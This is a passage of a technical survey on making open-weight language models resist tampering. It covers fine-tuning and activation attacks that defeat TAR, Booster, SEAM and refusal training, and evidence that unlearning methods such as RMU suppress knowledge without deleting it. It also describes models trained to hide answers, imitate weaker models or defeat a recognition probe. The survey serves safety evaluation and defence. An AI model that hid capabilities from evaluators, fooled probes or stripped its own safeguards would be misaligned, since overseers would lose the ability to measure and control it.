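Hossain and colleagues included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the 21 models in TamperBench. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a demanding general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that loss, 0.08 came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. TamperBench limits how much ability a model can lose in an attack relative to its own starting score, so the attacked TAR model was also far less capable than the others.

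The team then applied seven defences to three eight-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With better settings, Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no setting of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82. Larger models were no safer. The same type of fine-tuning raised the score of an undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93.

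TamperBench tests only refusal, whereas TAR's better results concern hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues checked those results by rerunning three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with the training data in a different random order each time. In the published results, two of the attacks had failed completely and one had partly succeeded. In the reruns, each attack's best run produced a model that scored above 60% on hazardous biology. Representation noising also failed when the data order changed. The original code had never shuffled the attacker's data, and once Qi and colleagues did so, the best of five runs at the higher learning rates produced a model about as harmful as one made by attacking the undefended model.

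TAR's developers later traced part of the discrepancy to a bug that made their test attacks reuse data orders from training. With the bug fixed, they find that the protection holds consistently for 500 steps but varies at 1,000. In their published paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from 5,000 in an earlier version.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining malicious instructions with a prewritten start to the model's answer substantially increased harmful answers, and so did removing refusal from the activations. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* likewise found that attacks that take little compute and no training can get past safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

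### When evaluators are the ones tampering

Evaluators use the attackers' methods too. A model may refuse a question, answer it badly on purpose, or know something that ordinary prompts don't bring out, so a low score shows only that the evaluator's prompts didn't elicit the ability. Che and colleagues therefore propose tampering with models to evaluate their capabilities more rigorously. If a model scores 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge and 65% after brief fine-tuning on related text, the evaluator learns that most of the knowledge was already there.

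On a hardened model the score might stay at 30%, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the knowledge was missing or the fine-tuning had been blocked. With TAR, someone who ran one of the original attacks once could have seen a score near 25% and concluded that the model knew almost nothing about hazardous biology, when another run of the same attack would have scored over 60%. Even without tampering, an early TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read its full answers. TAR's developers blame contaminated training data for that weakness, and the corrected version doesn't have it.

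A self-destructing model is misleading in a different way, because evaluators' own fine-tuning can destroy the ability they are looking for. In the strongest attack on SEAM, harmfulness was zero because the model could no longer say anything useful. Reporting only that score would make the model look perfectly safe, but also measuring its general ability would show that it had collapsed. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could reveal a dangerous ability that returns briefly before the model collapses.

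Hardening a model with TAR may give evaluators only a fairly narrow blind spot. Models hardened to restrict knowledge of biology or chemistry still improved by four to five points on economics questions after ordinary fine-tuning, so an evaluator could probably still use fine-tuning to find a hidden ability in an unrelated area.

Developers can run these tests before hardening the model. This works well for dangerous knowledge, because the unhardened model presumably knows at least as much as the hardened one. Testing it therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an attacker could recover. Developers who keep a copy of the unhardened model can also test it with better methods invented later. But few developers seem to do this kind of testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for evaluating models with their safeguards removed, finds no sign in public disclosures that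 developers of open-weight models do it thoroughly. Outside evaluators would also need access to the unhardened copy, which could leak.

Testing a model before hardening it also can't reveal faults that the hardening creates, so the hardened model needs testing too. Qi and colleagues found that their TAR model answered some harmful questions that the original would have refused. It also became overly cautious about innocent biology questions.

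### Correcting a hardened model later

Developers usually correct a released model by training it further, so a defence against fine-tuning could interfere with corrections, depending on what they train the model to do. These defences resist training towards harmful answers, so training a model to be more careful, or better at mathematics, should mostly still work. Experiments on harmless tasks support this. After fine-tuning on several data-to-text tasks, a noised Llama-2-7B performed about as well as the original.

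Corrections close to the protected subject are harder. The obvious remedy for the TAR model's excessive caution about biology is to fine-tune it on good answers to ordinary biology questions, but some of those answers will resemble what TAR trained the model to resist. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns that if hazardous text gets into a user's training data, the model may perform poorly. Fine-tuning could also undo the protection. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text covering biology knowledge its developers had meant it to keep, much of the hazardous knowledge came back. In a model hardened with representation noising, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions.

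Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model hardened with SEAM on 2,000 sensitive but innocent requests to correct this sort of overcaution. Wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, while refusals of unsafe requests fell only from 100% to 98%. The same training on the undefended model reduced wrongful refusals from 24% to 14% and refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to 90%. So hardening doesn't always make correction harder, and here it seems to have made it safer. However, the test covered only one kind of fault in one fairly small model, and the training data contained nothing harmful.

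None of these experiments tested whether a hardened model can be corrected by finding the component responsible for a fault and editing it. With SEAM, such an edit might work normally, because the trap depends on the direction of a training step, and a targeted edit needn't change the weights in that direction. With representation noising, the overseer would first have to find the fault in activations that the defence makes uninformative by design.

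The developer can also go back to the unhardened copy, correct it, and harden it again. For TAR, this means repeating 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 steps, and then checking the new model for faults introduced by the hardening. A company that downloaded only the hardened model can't do this. Wang and colleagues found that if a self-destructing model collapses when the company fine-tunes it, the damage is extremely hard to undo.

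## Knowledge removed after training

Defences against harmful fine-tuning mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to stop attackers from using it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past every refusal gains nothing. If it works, it would also help overseers, who wouldn't have to monitor knowledge the model lacks. But a model can give exactly the same answers whether the knowledge has been deleted or only suppressed, meaning that the model still has it but no longer expresses it.

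### How a model can keep what it no longer says

Suppose one of the toy networks with known features outputs ReLU(s + b) for a feature, where s is the feature's signal and b is a learned constant. With s = 0.6 and b = −0.1, the output is 0.5. Lowering b to −1 makes the output zero, but s is still 0.6, so resetting b to −0.1 restores the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that restoring one constant in a small network partly exposed a suppressed feature. It cautions that language models may not unlearn in the same way.

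A language model could also hide knowledge at its last step, where it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 1 and 3 for "2005" and "2004" give the same probabilities as scores of 6 and 8. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2026) proved that a direction in the activations that shifts all the scores equally can carry any amount of information about the right answer without any of it reaching the output.

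They also found a real case when they asked unlearned models what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. One model answered 2004, but a decoder they had trained on activations three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005.

An overseer who tests only that model's answers would conclude that it has forgotten the knowledge. Developers may rely on such tests to make the "inability" safety case that Shah and colleagues describe, which argues from capability evaluations that the system can't cause the harm in question. A model with a suppressed capability can pass those evaluations, and an attacker with the weights may need only a few training steps to restore the capability.

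### RMU

Most of the experiments on this question include RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the original model's activations there, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets the target's size. In outline, training minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on text to forget, plus α·‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on text to keep.

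The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards one meaningless vector. The second term protects everything else, and α sets how strongly. In the usual version, training changes weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

A model can meet this objective by scrambling what a layer passes on, without losing the stored facts. In the comparison with TAR, fine-tuning attacks undid most of RMU's effect. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined the weights of two open-weight models directly and located "concept vectors", sets of weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran.

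### Refusing a question but recognising the answer

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, found that no existing method could remove a capability, keep it removed when the weights were attacked and leave neighbouring skills intact. They tested models with between 67 million and eight billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl.

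In the geography experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about certain places, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest candidates, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the defended models whether each candidate was the capital, yes or no, and took the one with the strongest "yes". This method needed no extra training. When the true answer was among the candidates, the defended models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

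The trick would not have helped an attacker here. Across all 159 facts, including those where the true answer wasn't on the list, the defended models were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time. Capitals are easy, and an attacker looking for rarer knowledge might have no helper that can suggest the right answer. The result is still good evidence that the defended models hadn't lost the facts.

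Changing the form of the question also revealed knowledge that remained after RMU. The deepest edits cut the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%, but their responses to the yes-or-no questions still identified the true answer for every fact tested. All 24 RMU configurations damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

### Refusal as the remaining protection

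If the knowledge survives, the model's safety again depends on refusal. Proud and Fram therefore attacked models that refused questions about film directors, including five protected by Muhamed and colleagues' decoy directions. They searched for up to three directions whose removal from the weights would stop the refusals. Removing the directions they found cut refusal rates in all five protected models from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%.

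Those models then named the right director less often than an undefended model did, but ranked the right one first among four candidates 94% to 99% of the time. The gap between naming and recognising is hard to interpret because Proud and Fram measured the two on different questions and accepted an attack only if ranking accuracy stayed above 90%.

They also trained models to refuse while the refusal direction was missing, much as Yu and colleagues had done. Under attacks that remove directions, these models kept 88.8% to 99.9% of their refusals, while models with ordinary refusal training kept none. Fine-tuning defeated both kinds within eight steps, the smallest number tested, so these models may have lasted slightly longer than the ordinary ones, but not long enough to matter to an attacker.

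### What probes find after unlearning

Probes can check for suppressed knowledge without attacking the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from forensics. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The paper's version gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at each option. Over questions the model can answer, it averages the difference between the activation at the right option and the mean activation at the wrong ones, which gives a direction in activation space. On a new question, the test takes the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction as the one the model "recognises".

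Dingeto applied this to models that hide answers and to an RMU model, mostly using versions of Gemma-2-9B. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Right option recognised | Same test on questions the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Answers properly only with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit breakers | 90% | about 30% |
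| RMU | 39% | 35% |

When a model hid an answer, the probe could usually still detect it. After unlearning with RMU, the probe did hardly better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. The probe had more difficulty with a model trained to imitate a weaker one, with 63% recognition on the questions where that model concealed the answer. Dingeto treats the RMU result as evidence of erasure, but only in the sense that prompts, passwords and triggers can't recover the answer, and accepts that fine-tuning might.

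Reisizadeh and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about RMU. They trained a decoder at each layer on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material to write out the answers in words, then tested it on the rest. Simple linear probes had suggested that RMU worked well on hazardous biology. The decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from models treated with two other methods, even though those methods did worse on the usual multiple-choice test.

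The two findings are compatible if RMU scrambles the pattern that a simple probe reads but leaves traces that a more flexible decoder can use. However, a flexible decoder can also learn the material from its own training questions. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so questions about the same author may appear in both the decoder's training and test sets. Training the same decoder on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much the decoder learns this way.

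*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations. The vector was computed without the forgotten facts, so it is very unlikely to supply them itself. Adding it recovered over half of the performance that unlearning had removed in English, and part of it in other languages.

A probe's failure to detect knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was deleted. RMU can even leave an overseer worse off than plain suppression would, because a simple probe no longer detects the knowledge but fine-tuning can still restore it.

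Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to close the gap with PARS, an unlearning method that repeatedly trains probes on several layers and then changes the model so those probes fail. PARS helped somewhat. After a fine-tuning attack, the PARS model scored 45.3 on knowledge of news stories it was supposed to forget, compared with 49.5 for the best of the other methods and 63.7 before unlearning.

An auditor shouldn't rely on the same kind of probe to check a model trained this way. Dingeto trained a model to keep its abilities while driving the recognition signal to zero, and the probe then failed even after Dingeto refitted it to that model. PARS has a different aim, but if a probe fails on a PARS model, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may now store it in a form the probe misses.

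### Narrow and broad edits

Facts are easier to test for than skills, because a skill can fail in many ways. Proud and Fram used RMU to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl. They ran the model's programs against tests and checked that it could still write Python and Bash. A run counted as a clean stop if the model lost at least about half of its Perl performance without losing too much of anything else.

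Changing only the model's seventh layer produced a clean stop in all five runs. Performance declined smoothly, and in a pilot run the failed programs still looked like Perl. But fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance every time. For example, a model that fell from solving 94% of the problems to 41% would recover to at least 67%.

Changing more layers gave a clean stop in at most two of five runs for any set of layers. In one run that changed all 36, the share of problems solved fell slowly to 45.5% and then dropped to 11.4% within six training steps. The decline was even faster with representation noising, where the share of Perl performance lost jumped from 55–64% to 76–93% in a single step in all eight runs. A developer would have to check the model almost continuously to stop at the right moment. In another set, three of five runs damaged Bash before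 they had removed enough Perl. Adding Bash to the text that the model was supposed to keep didn't help, since all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

The broad edits in the pilot runs mostly left the model producing truncated or empty answers. An overseer who saw only the Perl score might conclude that the model had lost the skill, when it might only have stopped finishing its programs.

Developers thus seem to face a conflict between locality and durability, because an edit small enough to be clean is also easy to undo. Proud and Fram showed that the narrow edits were fragile, but they didn't show that broader ones last longer. They also caution that they did not isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the sets also differed in the position of their layers, the number of weights training could change and the strength of the edit. Even with the number of layers fixed at three,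 changing layers 6, 18 and 30 made the model collapse in the pilot runs, while changing layers 4, 7 and 11 produced no steady decline. The conflict was also milder for facts about film directors, where every set of layers produced a clean stop in at least two of five runs.

Very gentle edits can also disappear when the developer saves the model. Developers usually train with weights stored as 32-bit numbers but often release them in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 is lost to rounding. With two gentler unlearning methods, the drop in the log-probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training.

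Rounding weakened the gentlest attacks in the same way. It erased 82% of the performance that one of them had recovered, but attackers who used larger steps kept almost all of their gains. Rounding therefore doesn't protect the model, but it can mislead an overseer who tests the training copy instead of the file that people will download.

### Finding the knowledge before removing it

If interpretability could show where a model stores a piece of knowledge, a developer might delete it there and leave everything else alone. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found early evidence for this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited three language models' knowledge of which sport certain athletes play, and compared ways of choosing which parts of the model to train.

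One way to locate a fact in a model is to trace which parts most affect the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that this mostly finds the parts that turn the fact into words. They instead searched for the layers that retrieve it, by training probes on each layer and noting where the probes could suddenly identify an athlete's sport.

They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information when they edited the lookup layers, and up to 63% when they edited the parts that most affect the answer. In the second case, probes on early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. But the relearning test was informative on only one of their tasks, because on the others all the edits were either too easy or too hard to undo.

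In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled where the knowledge was stored. They picked a random tenth of the vectors that a model's layers use to store facts, and taught the model about invented authors by changing only those. Then they removed the facts by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Targeting the vectors that had been trained on the facts made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods, including RMU, on either of two models.

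These results seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured how much a model forgets for a given loss of other knowledge, while Guo and colleagues found the largest difference when they tested relearning and new forms of question. Suppose a weight that stores a fact adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Setting that weight to 0 gives the same output as leaving it alone and adding −3 somewhere else, so the two methods look equally good on the first measure. But the second method leaves the fact in the model, and an attacker only has to undo the −3 to recover it.

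*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers put invented people's personal details into chosen weights of two models, with one and seven billion parameters. Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but mostly missed those weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method that changed only those weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks. So targeting the right weights seems to make removal more durable, at least when somebody knows exactly which weights they are. In this experiment and the one by Lee and colleagues, the researchers had confined the facts to particular weights, which ordinary training doesn't do.

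### Removal guided by sparse autoencoders

In an ordinary model, a developer has to find the location with an imperfect tool. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a method called PISCES:

1. It finds dictionary features linked mainly to words about the concept, such as Harry Potter, and a person checks them.
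2. It uses the SAE to rewrite the model's weight vectors as combinations of features.
3. Where a vector strongly contains one of the chosen features, it sets that feature to a negative value.
4. It converts the result back into ordinary weights.

To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept, after deleting any passage that contained an answer to a test question. An improvement therefore suggests that the answers were still in the weights. Accuracy is given here as a share of the original model's:

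| Method | Gemma 2 2B, after removal | Gemma 2 2B, after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B, after removal | Llama 3.1 8B, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% | 7.7% | 65.4% |

PISCES did clearly better than RMU after relearning, but both models regained more than half of their original accuracy, so a lot of the knowledge had survived. PISCES worked best when the SAE had clear features for the concept, as with golf and baseball. It did worse on uranium, where the SAE had no such features. Uranium is closer to the kind of knowledge developers would want to remove.

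Proud and Fram repeated the test and again found that PISCES resisted relearning better than RMU. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features. Several of the resulting models also resisted relearning, even though the random edits had removed less knowledge to begin with. This weakens the case for interpretability, because some of the durability may come from the kind of edit rather than from finding the right features. The random edits weren't fully matched for the damage they did, so Proud and Fram call the result inconclusive.

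Their three other attempts to find knowledge first went no better. Two used methods that split a model's weights into simpler components:

- In a 67-million-parameter model, no setting could delete a fact without harming its neighbours, even for the facts used to tune the method.
- In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the located components lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged neighbouring facts. RMU, which doesn't try to locate anything, removed about 70 points, though Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects at that depth.

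In the last attempt, they reset the embeddings of 140 names in the small model, which cut recall of the related facts to 6%. Copying in the embeddings from a similar model brought recall back to 82%. But the copied embeddings also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model trained without those names. The embeddings therefore carry information of their own, so the recovery doesn't show that the facts had survived deeper in the network.

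### Entanglement and the cost of removal

Proud and Fram attribute part of these failures to ordinary training, which scatters related concepts across shared weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether such sharing increases the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then unlearned biology from each. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one, both with RMU and with a method that directly raises the loss on biology text. With a third method, the difference was small and uncertain.

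Wybitul and colleagues measured separation as the distance between the final activations for the two kinds of text, which is closer to measuring overlap than functional entanglement. But their training also directed biology into its own small set of weights, so the experiment can't show which kind of entanglement caused the damage.

Either way, it suggests a drawback of defences that rely on entanglement. Proud and Fram propose binding refusal to the computations that a dangerous skill needs. If those computations also supported harmless skills, a developer who later deleted the dangerous one would probably do more damage to the rest of the model.

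## Capabilities kept out or kept separate during training

The simplest way to keep a dangerous skill out of a model is to filter the pretraining data, the large body of text that the model learns from before any safety training. Another is to confine the skill to certain parts of the network during training and delete those parts before release. Neither method depends on making a safeguard hard to find, so both are a good test of whether tamper resistance has to make a model harder to interpret.

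### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological weapons as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those it judged hazardous.

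Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search caught.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on hazardous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

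The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, which took about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models given circuit breakers after pretraining, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breakers but brought back no hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

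Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in front of each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. (An attacker who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to read it.)

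The researchers also trained models on false information about hazardous biology, which might have obscured any accurate knowledge that remained. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### How much relearning it takes

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is finding good training material, since the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make. The attack is much easier for someone who already has such material.

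Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got far lower figures in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers then made it as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so some of this recovery probably came from adapting to how papers are written. Predicting papers is also an easier target than answering expert questions.

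Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the number of tokens needed for relearning to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, though still only 0.010% of the tokens in pretraining. They don't know why it works. The model may contain less medical knowledge, or it may organise its knowledge differently, and an overseer would want to know which.

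How little a model seems to know before an attack is a poor predictor of how much text it needs to relearn the material. In a small model, one version of the suppression method raised the loss on medical papers by 0.47 and another raised it by 10.99, but relearning took almost the same amount of text in both cases.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information about a task can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Suppose a model computes a·x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. But a single training step can change a to 1, because the model already receives x in a form it can use directly.

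Rosati and colleagues also retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. In a short attack, the strictly filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. A version of the filtered model that gave the same answers before the attack reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. On questions the models had not trained on, the equivalent version scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so some of the gap remained. These differences are uncertain because each attack was run only three times. The attack also lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original tests. Still, the result shows that part of the measured resistance can come from how a model's weights happen to be arranged rather than from missing knowledge.

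### What an overseer can read in a filtered model

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after the unlearning method RMU.

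Rathi and Radford used an interpretability tool to help build this filter. They took an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the activations of a model other than the one they were training, picked out 600 dictionary features related to medicine, and used them to label tokens in a sample of documents. They then trained a small classifier on those labels to filter the rest.

Rathi and Radford also trained probes on the filtered models. These probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model mainly distinguishes familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough to recognise medical text but not to tell medical fields apart.

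This loss is harmless as long as the model knows nothing about the subject, but it matters more if an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt. A monitor could then detect that the model was working on something medical but might not be able to tell a question about migraines from one about spreading an infection.

Filtering also made the models easier or harder to control afterwards, depending on the method. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

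None of this explains how a filtered model works internally. O'Brien and colleagues list the mechanisms behind deep and shallow ignorance as an open question, and they released their models partly so that interpretability researchers could study this question.

### Training a capability into removable parts

Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in English documents, even though its developers had tried to train it only on English. Stricter filters miss less but throw away more useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

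Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, copes better with missed material. It trains on all the data but controls which parts of the network learn from which text. In their main experiments on language models, it works like this:

1. The developer adds extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. The model trains on everything. On text the developer wants it to forget, the whole network makes the prediction, but a mask blocks or weakens updates to the original neurons in those layers. The extra neurons therefore do most of the learning.
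3. The developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Suppose a model's answer to a question about viruses is u + v, where the developer will keep the weight u and delete the weight v. Both start at 0, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(u + v − 1)². One ordinary training step of size 0.5 moves both weights to 0.5. The answer is now right, but half of it is stored in u and remains after v is deleted. With gradient routing, the mask keeps u at 0 while v climbs towards 1, so deleting v brings the answer back to 0.

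If the labels miss a similar question, the model trains on it without a mask. Because v already supplies the answer, the error is close to zero and u hardly changes. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If a filter missed the same question, the model would learn the answer in the weights that the developer keeps. In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption let gradient routing remove knowledge better than filtering whenever some labels were missing, though the model also became worse at other stories.

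Absorption can also create a feature that people can read. Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single activation dimension. The words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though nobody had labelled them. Adding one number to that dimension made the model write about California.

### Relearning results and costs

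Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves some of the model's existing attention heads and neurons for the knowledge to be removed. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved parts. The developer switches those parts off for some of the text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text uses and updates the whole model.

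They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting these parts, they fine-tuned the model on biology articles until it predicted them as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
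| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two-thirds as much text as learning it the first time. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge about as much as losing 5 or 6% of the computing power would.

The researchers trained bilingual models and removed Spanish to measure how much unlabelled material leaks into the parts of a model that remain. With 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, those parts learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. Leakage fell as models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

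*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to five billion parameters. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language each had their own removable module. At every model size, removing modules gave results close to those of filtering. It also took only one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering would need five runs.

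When only half of the training data had labels, removable modules were more effective than filtering at removing capabilities. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%.

### Copying behaviour into a new network

A developer who has already trained a model can get some of the same benefit from distillation, which means training one network, the student, to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

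Both students learned to match the English-only model's outputs almost exactly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual still had traces of Korean in its weights and relearned the language quickly. The other student, which had never learned Korean, was about as slow as the English-only model.

Even without a clean model for a student to imitate, the developer can suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh student on the suppressed model's outputs. The student mostly learns what that model still expresses.

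Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the model only partly. They changed each of its weights to

(1 − α)·(old weight) + α·β·(random number),

then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random number of 0.5, a weight of 2.0 becomes 0.83. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

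The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model that other people use. The method slowed the model's relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model on too little text.

Distillation, like retraining refusal, can outdate the developer's existing explanations of the model, because a student that starts from random weights can implement the same behaviour differently internally.

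### Whether durable removal needs entanglement

These experiments are good evidence that a developer can make the removal of a capability last much longer without the functional entanglement expected under the obfuscation argument. How hard it is to teach a model a skill it never learned depends on how much related knowledge it already has.

Dangerous knowledge is hard to filter out when it is entangled with useful knowledge. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is also ordinary biology, so a narrow filter leaves an attacker with plenty to build on, while a broad one damages the model. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical text raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Removable modules might separate capabilities more precisely, but Roland and colleagues accept that clean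 separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

Leaving a skill out also doesn't stop anyone from adding it later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some dangerous capabilities of Evo 2, a model of DNA, improved when it was fine-tuned on the viral genomes its developers had excluded.

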